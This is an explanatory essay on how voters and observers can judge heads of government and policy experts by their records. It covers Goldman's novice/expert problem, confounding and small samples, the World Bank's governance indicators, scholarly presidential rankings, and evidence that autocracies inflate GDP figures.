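# Judging rulers and policy experts by their track records

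## What a track record is and why politics makes it hard to read

A track record is a person's, institution's or system's past decisions, results and forecasts, used as evidence of how they will do in the future. Patients ask how a surgeon's earlier operations went, investors look up a fund's returns, and voters weigh a president's years in office before granting another term. Governments also consider past work when they pick economic advisers, and the question of how to judge a track record now arises for AI systems that might advise on policy or make it. The practice is common, but it is much less clear how well it works in politics. Economists have mostly studied rulers' results, while psychologists have mostly studied experts' forecasts. Philosophers started with the person who judges the track record.

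### Choosing whom to trust without being an expert

That person usually knows less than the people she is judging. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The modern discussion owes most to the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a layperson, or novice, listening to two self-declared experts who contradict each other. She needs them because she doesn't know enough to settle the question herself. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that laypeople must rely on experts blindly, and Goldman wanted to see whether the novice could do better. He defined an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply it to new questions, so the novice has to look for signs of both.

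Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might find when judging between two experts: the arguments they make against each other, the number of other experts on each side, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past track records. Arguments help a little, since a novice can notice that one side keeps leaving objections unanswered, but a well-coached speaker can look good on that test too. The number of experts on each side is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose Ann believes some claim, and Ben believes whatever Ann believes. How far Ann's opinion should move the novice depends on the probability that she would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would believe it if it were false. Adding Ben's opinion multiplies this ratio by a second one, the probability that he agrees with Ann when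 the claim is true divided by the probability that he agrees with her when it is false. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the novice learns nothing from him. The same holds if Ben follows Ann only 80% of the time, provided he does so equally often whether she is right or wrong. Credentials have a related weakness, because they rest on agreement with the people who award them. Bias is often the easiest thing to find out about, but both experts may have some.

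Goldman thought track records "may provide the novice's best source" of evidence. He acknowledged that grading an expert's past answers seems to take the expertise that the novice lacks, but answered that whether a statement lies beyond a layperson depends on when she considers it. In 2000, only someone with training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will know. If someone keeps making claims that laypeople can check only later, and keeps turning out right, the novice can infer that this person has some knowledge or method that others lack, without understanding what it is. Laypeople can check repairs in the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner has no idea what will fix it, but she can watch the mechanic apply a treatment and see the machine start working again sooner than untreated ones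 do.

Goldman also argued that such successes are not just luck. Anyone can guess right on a yes-or-no question, but many expert questions have so many possible answers that nobody gets them right by guessing. A doctor chooses one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not. A few verified experts can also help establish many more, since they can train others and vouch for them.

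He called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", partly because novices seldom have access to the records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up the past performance of two expert witnesses. Later philosophers have been harsher. Grundmann, in *Experts*, accepts the argument for sciences that make checkable predictions, such as astrophysics and chemistry, but he excludes politics and would have laypeople rely on scientific institutions and the consensus within them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that when a record is easy to read, people have generally read it and settled the dispute, so the remaining disputes are those in which the record itself is contested. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, holds that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Levy's observation seems right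 about most quarrels between experts, but a voter has less of an excuse for not reaching a judgment, because elections come on a fixed date and she has to make something of the incumbent's record even if the evidence is unclear or poor.

### Surgeons, weather forecasters and heads of government

A weather forecaster's track record is easy to judge. She publishes a forecast every day, everybody can see two days later whether it rained, and hardly anyone disputes what counts as rain. A surgeon performs many similar operations, learns within weeks or months how most of them turned out, and works in a profession that broadly agrees on what a good outcome is. Research on expertise has identified similar conditions. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), the psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that experts are most competent when a problem can be broken into parts, a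 verifiable standard exists and feedback comes regularly. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment and Klein the skill of people such as fire captains, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance the expert has had to learn its regularities. Medicine and firefighting do fairly well by that test, while long-term political forecasting does about as badly as picking individual stocks.

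For a head of government, four obstacles stand between the record and any verdict on the person.

In politics, no one can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different ruler or if the same ruler had chosen another policy. Goldman's repair test depends on having a counterfactual, since the owner compares her machine with machines that nobody treated. Firefighters can roughly estimate one. Kahneman and Klein report that they recognise a good captain by judging that a fire would have spread less under one captain than under another, presumably because they have been to a great many fires. No one has comparable experience of pandemics. Levy gives the example of the COVID lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths and probably also did economic and psychological harm. Measuring either effect requires a comparison with the same country left open, which no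 one observed, and epidemiologists and economists have disagreed about the size of these effects.

A comparison is also of little use when the cases differ in other ways that affect the result, a problem called confounding. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who recommends new brake pads more often than your friends' mechanics do. He may be cheating you, or you may drive harder than your friends or on worse roads. To find out, you would need a wide sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random, but countries do not get their rulers at random. An oil exporter booms when the price rises, whoever is in office, and a country that throws out its government at the bottom of a recession often hands the next one a recovery. Chance also moves growth a good deal from one decade to the next. Better data alone would not solve this. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra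 suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while other work finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. These findings might all be true, but the net effect remains in dispute, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

Officials, unlike weather forecasters, can influence the outcomes and figures on which others judge them. A government can lean on its statistical office, delay a bad number until after the vote, or borrow to pay for a boom whose costs fall on a successor. Officials can also shape the record without lying outright. In a study of reports on new cancer drugs that Goldman cites, 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to study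 their more promising drugs, which would shape the record without any false figures. False accusations of manipulation do damage as well. Levy points out that opponents of climate science claim that someone has manipulated the temperature record, a charge a layperson can hardly check. An opposition party can make the same charge against good growth figures that are honest.

Finally, a ruler makes few large decisions, and even a surgeon's record can contain too few cases to judge by. When England's National Health Service began to publish death rates for individual surgeons in 2013, researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) found that surgeons in some specialties operate too seldom for the figures to reveal a bad one. One of the researchers, Jenny Neuburger, says in LSHTM's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*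 that such reporting should use fairly frequent outcomes or cover the whole team or hospital. A later analysis of six procedures, summarised in PSNet's *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (2016), also found that surgeons with raised death rates would be hard to identify.

Suppose the normal death rate for an operation is 1%, and a dangerous surgeon loses 2% of patients. Over a hundred operations each, the dangerous surgeon has about a 40% chance of recording one death or none, and an ordinary surgeon has about a 26% chance of recording two or more. As a result, many readers of the published tables would pick the wrong surgeon.

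A head of government may face one war, one banking crisis and one epidemic in a whole term, and how she handled the banks is weak evidence of how she would handle the epidemic. A single success can count for a great deal if it would be very unlikely without expertise, as with Goldman's moon landing. But economies usually grow whatever the president does, so a good growth figure is closer to a right answer on a yes-or-no question, which could easily be a lucky guess.

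### Results, decisions and forecasts

People who cite a ruler's track record often mix up three records, which can support different judgments of her. The record of results is what happened while she was in charge. The record of decisions is what she chose, judged by what she could have known at the time. The record of forecasts is what she predicted.

Suppose an agriculture minister's advisers put the chance of a drought at 40%. She sells the emergency grain reserve to cover a budget gap and announces that there will be no drought. It rains, so the result is good and her one forecast came true. Her decision was still reckless unless the budget gap was very grave, and a minister who made a habit of such decisions would sooner or later preside over a famine. Levy's brake pads are a smaller example of the same distinction. If they work well, the mechanic is good at fitting them, but you still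 don't know whether you needed new ones.

Goldman's argument applies most directly to forecasts, and to repairs that amount to forecasts ("do this and it will run again"). He restricted his paper to what he called cognitive experts, who know things and can answer new questions. He set aside people whose expertise is a skill, such as violinists and billiards players, though he admitted that the boundary is not sharp. Grundmann similarly distinguishes experts who competently do things from experts who competently judge. An economic adviser mostly judges, and a president judges too, but much of a president's job (holding a coalition together, getting a ministry to act, choosing whom to believe) looks more like doing. So Goldman's case for track records applies fairly well to policy experts and less well to rulers. Track records offer a fair way to test policy experts, but the experts may fail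 the test. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers' forecasts, notes that political experts in a long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock predicted outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did.

### The case of President X

Suppose President X has governed a country for eight years and is asking for another term. The government says the economy grew by 5.6% a year in that time, but the corrected figure is 5.0%. Neighbouring countries grew by 2% a year over the same period, and the country itself grew by 3% a year under its other rulers. The table shows how these differences compound over eight years for an economy that starts at 100.

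| | Growth per year | Size after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| President X, as reported | 5.6% | 155 |
| President X, corrected | 5.0% | 148 |
| Same country, other rulers | 3.0% | 127 |
| The region | 2.0% | 117 |

A voter can be confident that the country did well under X, compared with both its neighbours and its own past. The correction reduced X's lead by 0.6 points a year but left most of it intact. She can be less sure how much of the lead to credit to X. The country grew three points a year faster than the region under X, but it was already growing one point faster under other leaders, so two points is a more sensible first guess at X's contribution. That guess could be too high if the price of the country's main export happened to rise during those years, or too low if X inherited a ruined banking system. Eight years of growth are also not eight separate tests of X, because one lucky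 break or one good reform can raise growth in every year that follows.

Her choice is easier than a full verdict on X because she only has to compare X with a challenger. If the challenger has never governed, the best available guess for him is something like the country's usual 3% growth, and X's record gives her some reason to expect more than that from X. How much more depends on information that isn't in the table. The table shows only growth. It leaves out whether X's decisions were sound, what X predicted, how the gains were shared, how much the state borrowed and how many of X's critics are in prison.

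## Deciding what counts as governing well

A voter could look up everything that the growth table leaves out about President X, including whether the country was safe from attack, but she would still have to decide how much each fact should count. A farmer who has known hunger can reasonably put growth first, since an economy growing 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, while one growing 3% takes more than 23. A newspaper editor can just as reasonably put liberty first. Someone who lives near a hostile border may care most about the army, and a young parent about the debt that X will leave to the next generation. Two voters can agree on every figure in X's record and still disagree about whether X governed well, without either being mistaken.

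### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose ruler A scores 9 out of 10 on growth, 3 on liberty and 4 on equality, while ruler B scores 5, 8 and 6. If the three count equally, A averages 5.3 and B averages 6.3. If growth counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, A averages 6.8 and B averages 5.8.

| | Growth | Liberty | Equality | Equal weights | 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
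| Ruler B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

B wins by a point when growth, liberty and equality are weighted equally, and A wins by a point when growth gets 60% of the weight. If liberty and equality split the remainder evenly, A takes the lead once growth's share passes about 47%. Equal weights may seem neutral, but they treat growth as exactly as important as liberty. Their effect also depends on how the judge draws up the list, because splitting liberty into press freedom and free elections doubles its weight relative to each of the other criteria.

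The scale matters too. Suppose A's economy grew by 4.5% a year and B's by 2.5%, and the judge awarded two points for each percentage point. A stricter judge, who gives a 10 only for growth of 10% a year, would give A 4.5 and B 2.5. With the same 60/20/20 weights, B now wins by 4.3 to 4.1. So a judge can announce her weights and still influence the result by deciding what earns a 10.

An average also lets a ruler make up for a bad score under one heading with a good score under another. In the table, A would beat B on the 60/20/20 weights by 6.2 to 5.8 even if A's liberty score were zero. People who think that no amount of growth can make up for a police state will reject averages and demand a minimum score on liberty before they look at anything else.

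### An index of governance

A voter who doesn't trust herself to do all this might turn to an index that specialists have built. One of the most widely used is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. According to *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments* (Kelly, 2025), the credit rating agencies Moody's, S&P and Fitch rely heavily on WGI scores when they grade how safe it is to lend to a government.

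*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the World Bank revised in December 2025. It defines governance as "the traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised" and divides it into six dimensions: how far citizens can choose their government and hold it to account, how secure the political order is, how well the state delivers services and carries out policy, how good its regulation is, how far people respect the law, and how well the country controls corruption. The World Bank takes more than 400 indicators from 35 existing sources, of which 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are ratings by experts. All the sources record perceptions, such as whether people think officials take bribes, because bribery is seldom documented and governments can manipulate official statistics more easily than outsiders'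 opinions.

The World Bank's staff first put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a scale of 1 to 4 becomes 0.33. They average the answers within each source, which stops a source with many questions from counting for more. Then they treat each source as a noisy signal of something nobody can observe directly. In symbols, the rating that source *k* gives country *c* in year *t* is

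*y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) × [g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t)]*

Here *g* is the true quality of governance, *α* and *β* adjust for how high the source's scores tend to be and how widely they vary, and *ε* is the source's error. Sources whose errors vary less get more weight. If *σ²(k)* is the variance of source *k*'s error, the source's weight is 1/*σ²(k)* divided by 1 plus the sum of these terms for all the sources.

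Suppose two sources cover a country, with error variances of 0.5 and 1. Dividing 1 by each variance gives 2 and 1. The sources get weights of 2/4 and 1/4, and the world average gets the remaining 1/4. If the better source puts the country one unit above the world average and the other puts it two units above, the estimate is one unit above, with a 90% margin of error of about ±0.8. A country with more or better sources gets a narrower margin. The World Bank also converts each estimate to a score from 0 to 100, where 0 and 100 represent hypothetical countries with the worst and best possible marks.

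Jiang and colleagues publish the six dimensions separately because they consider a single overall index too broad to interpret. That is sensible, but it leaves voters to decide how much weight each dimension gets. The definitions also involve choices. Regulatory quality means policies that promote the private sector, so a government that nationalised industry for the sake of equality could score badly on it. None of the six dimensions covers how a country shares out its income or what it leaves to later generations, so much of B's advantage on equality would not show up in the scores.

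The indicators are also a poor guide to individual rulers. Jiang and colleagues compared countries' scores in 2004 and 2024 and used a strict test, counting a change only if the margins of error for the two years did not overlap. On average across the six dimensions, about 7% of economies improved and 6% declined, so most countries showed no clear change over twenty years, usually under several leaders. The World Bank also carries a source's last rating forward until a new one appears, so a new president's early scores can partly reflect her predecessor's government. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the WGI to judge particular reforms.

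The main criticism of the WGI is that they may lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they are meant to measure. Thomas (2009) raised this question in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* If the indicators aren't valid, researchers and officials have "wrong data, rather than poor data", which careful averaging can't fix. Thomas argued in part that the definitions of the dimensions had too little basis in theory.

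Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the indicators, replied to Thomas in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"* (2009). They argued that since scholars have no agreed definition of governance, it is reasonable to propose one, and that anyone with a better definition is free to build a rival index and show that it gives different scores, which Thomas had not done. They also criticized construct validity as a test. It requires a measure to correlate with whatever a theory predicts, so someone who picks measures this way will always find support for the theory. As an example, they imagined a theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt, a pattern that Australia and Zimbabwe fit. Their own corruption measure fails the test because its correlation with alphabetical order is only -0.06. The alphabetical order of the World Bank's three-letter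 country codes passes with a correlation of 0.85, although it contains no information about corruption.

This is a convincing reply to the demand for theory, but it does less for people who merely use the scores. A bond investor who dislikes the definition of regulatory quality is not going to build a rival index, so she still relies on somebody else's standard. The 2025 revision also did something close to what Kaufmann and colleagues had warned against. The World Bank dropped 27 political indicators, some of them because the evidence linking them to economic outcomes was weak. It dropped the right to assemble peacefully for that reason, though Jiang and colleagues call that right fundamental to democratic governance. A researcher who now uses the indicators to test whether good governance helps growth is using a measure that leaves out some of the parts least likely to show that it does.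 The removal was clearly a value judgment made in a technical document, though its practical effect is probably small, since scores with and without the 27 indicators have a correlation of 0.99.

A separate worry is that the WGI rely on perceptions. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions* argues against perception-based measures in general, but accepts that the WGI are arguably the best of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions. An expert who has just read that President X delivered 5.6% growth may well think better of X's civil service too, in which case growth is counted twice.

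### Asking historians

Another option is to ask people who know the records well for one overall rating of each ruler, and let each of them decide how much each consideration counts. The political scientists Rottinghaus and Vaughn (2024) invited 525 scholars, most of them specialists in the American presidency, to rate every president from 0 (failure) to 100 (great), and reported the results in *Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey*. They received 154 usable replies. Abraham Lincoln came first with an average of 93.87 in their table of results (the text beside it has a different figure), ahead of Franklin D. Roosevelt and George Washington, and Donald Trump came last with 10.92.

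The scholars split along party lines on recent presidents. Republican respondents ranked Ronald Reagan 5th and Democratic respondents ranked him 18th, while Barack Obama came 15th among Republicans and 6th among Democrats. The Republican figures need some caution. Every Republican average is a multiple of one sixteenth (Reagan's 80.56, for instance, is 80 9/16), which suggests that only sixteen Republicans took part. Reagan would have fallen behind Thomas Jefferson if one of those sixteen had rated him 20 points lower. Still, the parties' average ratings of Reagan differed by 22 points, which is probably too large a gap to be due to who happened to reply.

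Ranks also change over time. Between the 2015 and 2024 surveys, Andrew Jackson fell from 9th to 21st and Ulysses S. Grant rose from 26th to 17th. Rottinghaus and Vaughn explained in *Who experts consider to be the greatest president is changing* (2024) that most such changes came from shifting values among the scholars, not from new revelations. Recent politics also seems to affect how scholars rank past presidents. In Rottinghaus and Vaughn's first survey after Trump's first term, Reagan dropped seven places and John F. Kennedy gained six compared with 2018.

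Other surveys show the same movement. *Presidential greatness is rarely fixed in stone* (Goethals, 2023) describes the four surveys that the American television network C-SPAN ran between 2000 and 2021, in which historians scored presidents under ten headings, including economic management, moral authority and the pursuit of equal justice. Grant climbed from 33rd to 20th and Jackson dropped from 13th to 22nd, falling 18 places on moral authority alone. Historians had come to give more weight to Grant's efforts for freed slaves than to the scandals in his administration, and more weight than before to Jackson's expulsion of Native Americans from their land. They may well have been right to change their minds about Jackson, but they did so mostly because their standard had changed.

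Siena College in New York State has surveyed scholars on presidents since 1982. In Siena College Research Institute's *Siena's 7th Presidential Expert Poll 1982* (2022), 141 scholars scored presidents under twenty headings, and the institute gave each heading equal weight. Both Roosevelts, Lincoln, Washington and Jefferson have taken the top five places in all seven polls, in varying order. One of the headings is luck, which oddly counts for as much as integrity or handling of the economy. A participant complained in The Bulwark's *Ranking Presidents Is a Game, Not a Science* that nobody could tell whether luck should count in a president's favour or against him. Trump and Woodrow Wilson both had a pandemic during their terms, and the scholars ranked them 16th and 15th for luck.

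The same writer thought that the headings favoured busy presidents. Calvin Coolidge, who believed in restraint, came 32nd in the Siena poll, while James Polk, who provoked a war with Mexico to gain land, came 15th. The historian Richard Norton Smith noticed something similar in C-SPAN's 2017 survey, where all five presidents who held office between 1933 and 1969 were in the top ten. In the World Economic Forum's *The best US presidents, according to presidential historians* (2017), Smith explained this by saying that Franklin Roosevelt had reinvented the job and so set the criteria by which historians judge every president.

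PragerU, a conservative media organisation, thought the usual panels leaned left, so it recruited its own. It approached 535 scholars, journalists and politicians and published the verdicts of 155 of them in December 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). It asked them to consider the Constitution, prosperity, foreign policy and the difficulty of the times, and let each rater choose the weights. The table compares their rankings with those of the 2024 survey, which covered 45 presidents to PragerU's 42.

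| | Republican scholars, 2024 | Democratic scholars, 2024 | PragerU's raters, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lincoln | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F. D. Roosevelt | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Reagan | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| L. B. Johnson | 9 | 8 | 35 |
| Obama | 15 | 6 | 38 |
| Coolidge | 24 | 34 | 4 |
| Buchanan | 45 | 44 | 41 |

One of PragerU's raters gave Roosevelt a high mark for the war and a low one for the economy, and rated him average overall. Lyndon Johnson poses the same problem for raters on the left. He came 4th in The New Republic's *The 10 Best—and 10 Worst—Presidents in American History*, but more than one of the magazine's experts had put him on both lists. They all surely knew that Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act and escalated the war in Vietnam, but they had to decide how much the war should count against him.

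British academics have been ranking prime ministers since 2004, when the polling company MORI and the University of Leeds asked specialists to rate the success of each twentieth-century leader from 0 to 10. They put Clement Attlee first of twenty, ahead of Winston Churchill (Ipsos, *Rating British Prime Ministers*). Attlee was first again among post-war leaders in 2010, followed by Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, though *The Postwar Premiership League* (Theakston and Gill, 2011) found significant differences between the academics' rankings and the public's. He also came first in the 2021 survey of 93 academics from 44 universities (University of Leeds, *Professor Kevin Theakston co-authors article ranking post-war Prime Ministers*). Theresa May and Anthony Eden shared last place (The Conversation, *Theresa May joint worst post-war prime minister*).

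The British question differs from the American one. A prime minister can succeed at carrying out a bad programme, so a rater who disapproved of everything Thatcher did might still give her a nine for success. Results also weigh heavily. The University of Leeds' *Britain's post-war prime ministers ranked by politics experts* reports that in 2016 the academics placed David Cameron third from bottom, and nearly 90% of them named the referendum on leaving the European Union as his greatest failure. Some may have judged him more harshly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known result as more foreseeable than it was.

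### When raters agree

Despite these disputes, the raters agree a good deal. *More than politics* (2026) measures how closely the ratings of different groups match, where a correlation of 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. The correlation was .90 between the Republican and Democratic scholars in Rottinghaus and Vaughn's 2018 survey, and .77 between those Republicans and PragerU's raters. The Republican scholars therefore agreed more with the Democratic scholars than with PragerU's raters, who were on their own side of politics. According to the paper, many of PragerU's raters were journalists, activists or talk-show hosts, and a popular idea on the right treats Wilson as the president who set aside the Constitution and Coolidge as its defender. PragerU's raters gave Coolidge about 25 points more than the Republican scholars did.

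Some of the scholars' agreement surely comes from knowing the facts, but they also train in the same departments, read the same biographies and see each other's rankings in the press. Like Goldman's blind follower, raters who rely on one another add less evidence than the same number of independent raters would. Suppose that each scholar's own quirks move her rating of a president by about 10 points in one direction or the other, and that a habit of thought common to the profession moves every rating by 5 points in the same direction. Averaging 154 ratings cuts the effect of the quirks to less than one point (10 divided by the square root of 154), but leaves the shared 5 points unchanged.

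The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has proposed what such a habit might be. On his account, which Goethals adopts, historians picture a leader as strong, active and good, and think well of presidents who bring that picture to mind. Serving a long time in office helps, as does being a war hero or being assassinated. If Simonton is right, historians of both parties could agree closely on a ranking that depends partly on whether a president was assassinated.

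Grant's reputation is evidence that a consensus among historians can fail. In 1948 the historian Arthur Schlesinger Sr. polled his colleagues, who classed Grant as a failure along with Warren Harding, and a 1962 poll again ranked Grant second from last. The 2024 panel ranked him 17th of 45. If there is a single correct standard, at least one of these verdicts must be badly wrong; otherwise, the historians polled in 1948 agreed only about values, which is no evidence that they were accurate. Historians can't check their verdicts on Grant against an outcome, as weather forecasters can check whether it rained.

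The same problem affects the WGI. The World Bank gives more weight to sources with smaller estimated errors, but it has to infer those errors from the ratings because the true quality of governance is unknown. If several groups of experts make the same mistake, their agreement can make their ratings look more precise than they are. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, examined the effect of such correlated errors. Jiang and colleagues exclude expert ratings that openly draw on other sources in the index, but they cannot exclude experts who have merely read those sources. S&P Global supplies country risk scores that go into the WGI, and its rating agency uses the WGI to grade governments.

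Agreement between political opponents is stronger evidence about a leader than agreement between colleagues, because party loyalty and professional training can't easily explain it. Republicans, Democrats and PragerU's raters all put Washington and Lincoln in their top three and James Buchanan, who sided with the slave states, close to the bottom. Most leaders, however, fall somewhere in the middle, where their rank depends on the standard chosen.

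### Judging without an agreed standard

The simplest precaution against this is for a judge to fix the weights and scales before looking at the scores. A voter who decides at the start of X's term that growth will count for 40%, and that 6% a year will earn a ten, can't adjust either number later to suit her feelings about X. Her weights might still be bad, but she won't have chosen them to get the answer she wanted.

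The judge can also try several sets of weights and report where the answer changes. "A governed better if growth counts for more than about 47%" is more useful than a score of 6.8 alone, because readers with different values can each draw their own conclusion. Often the weights won't change the answer. A ruler who does better than a rival under every heading comes out ahead under any weights. The choice of weights within a dimension also makes little difference to the WGI. When Jiang and colleagues weighted all the sources equally, the results correlated with the originals at 0.97 or higher in every dimension.

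The most cautious course is to give up ranking and record only the harms that nearly every standard condemns, such as famine, massacre and torture. Utilitarians, libertarians and nationalists all condemn a famine, though for different reasons. Counting these harms doesn't require weighing growth against liberty, although someone still has to establish that the ruler was responsible. This approach would have identified many of the worst governments in history, including some with impressive growth figures. It helps little in judging President X, though, unless X has caused such harms. Most elections are between candidates who have not, so voters still have to weigh goods such as growth and liberty.

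## Checking the figures, the credit and the blame

A voter who judges a government by economic growth usually relies on that government's own figures. Officials can make their record look better without governing better by falsifying or suppressing statistics, or by claiming credit for good results and blaming others for bad ones. If their careers depend on a target, they can also meet it by neglecting whatever it doesn't measure.

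### Falsified and suppressed statistics

The Soviet government disliked the findings of its 1937 census and executed the civil servants in charge of it. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives this as an extreme example of statistical manipulation in its summary of work by the economist Luis Martinez. Governments that tamper with statistics today are usually more discreet, so Martinez needed a measure of economic activity that they could not manipulate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses the light that satellites record at night. Countries tend to get brighter as they get richer, and the autocracies being studied do not control the American agency that processes the images.

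Light is only a rough guide, because a country can grow through farming or office work without getting much brighter. Martinez therefore tested whether the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he scored each country's lack of freedom, *A*, from 0 to 6, using the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties. He then estimated

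*ln(GDP) = country + year + φ0 × ln(lights) + φ1 × A + φ2 × A² + φ3 × A × ln(lights)*

The country and year terms absorb permanent differences between countries and anything that affects the whole world in one year, such as a new satellite. In the freest countries, reported GDP rises by 0.238% (φ0) when lights grow by 1%. Each step away from freedom adds 0.012 percentage points (φ3). Dividing 0.012 by 0.238 gives about 5% of extra reported growth per step, or 30% for the least free countries, six steps down. If no government exaggerated, and light followed growth equally well under every regime, φ3 would be zero.

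The method can only detect exaggeration that is proportional to growth. If an autocrat added one point to the growth rate every year, that would change φ1 instead. But φ1 also reflects real differences between autocracies and democracies, so nobody could tell how much of it came from exaggeration.

Martinez tested whether autocracies might turn light into income differently for honest reasons, such as industrialising in another way. The make-up of the economy, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of the statistical office did not explain the gap. His better evidence is that the gap appears when governments have a reason to lie. It is larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that qualified for grants and cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for the poorest, it appears only after they have become too rich to qualify and no longer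 benefit from looking poor. It is also confined to the parts of GDP that depend on information from the government. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as trade, and concentrate on public investment and government consumption. An honest difference in economic structure would be unlikely to produce all of these patterns.

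The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its existence. In the published version, Martinez estimated it at about 35% for autocracies, so that true growth of 2% is officially reported as 2.7%. The draft, which used fewer years and countries, gives mostly lower estimates. It puts the exaggeration at 11% for all countries Freedom House classes as "not free" and, by the formula above, at about 30% for the least free. When Martinez estimated each level of freedom separately, the figure for the least free rose to 39%, but it fell to 22% when he used only changes in freedom within countries.

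Suppose Freedom House classes President X's country as "not free" and outside economists have already confirmed the 3% growth under its other rulers. Dividing the reported 5.6% by 1.11 gives a corrected figure of 5.0%. The table shows the corrected figure under the other estimates.

| Assumed exaggeration | X's growth after correction | Lead over the region | Lead over other rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
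| None | 5.6% | 3.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 11% | 5.0% | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 22% | 4.6% | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 4.3% | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 35% | 4.1% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 39% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |

X still leads in every row, but the lead over the other rulers shrinks by more than half from the top row to the bottom. These figures are also averages for a type of regime, so they can't show that X in particular lied. An honest autocrat would lose 0.6 points because of how other autocrats report their figures. That is harsh, but lenders and investors treat anyone with unaudited accounts in much the same way.

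Even when a government cannot write the official figures itself, it can put pressure on the people who do. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 (ANI, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*). President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025). He claimed, without offering evidence, that the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad" (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*). The BLS is part of the Labor Department but works without direction from it, and career civil servants do most of its work. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner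 in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless" (Fortune, 2025).

Large revisions happen because the BLS publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then updates it as late answers come in. Fewer employers now reply at all. Brett Matsumoto, the BLS economist Trump nominated to replace McEntarfer, told senators in June 2026 that he had never believed the agency was faking data (Miami Herald, *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics does not believe data*, 2026).

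The figures seem to be free of manipulation. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reported that no evidence of it had emerged in the year after the dismissal. The BLS announced job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. On the day the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published the largest revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal, again downwards. An intimidated agency would be unlikely to do that. But more than a third of the BLS's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has cut its sample of consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources. A 43-day government shutdown also left it with no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. None of this is falsification, and the underfunding goes back to administrations of both parties,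 but anyone who later judges this period will have less data.

Employees' fear of losing their jobs might also affect their work on the figures. The administration plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani she feared that this would extend to statisticians. The effect would be difficult to detect in a single number. It would show up, if at all, as a gap that opens over time between the official figures and the records of payroll companies, tax offices and state unemployment insurance schemes.

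### Claiming credit and avoiding blame

Even when the figures are accurate, it is still unclear who deserves the credit for them, and politicians try hard to influence the answer. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a reform gives two million people $60 each and takes $100 each from another million. The country gains $20 million overall. But if a dollar lost moves a voter twice as much as a dollar gained, a politician who backs the reform loses support, so she has a reason to drop it or hide her part in it.

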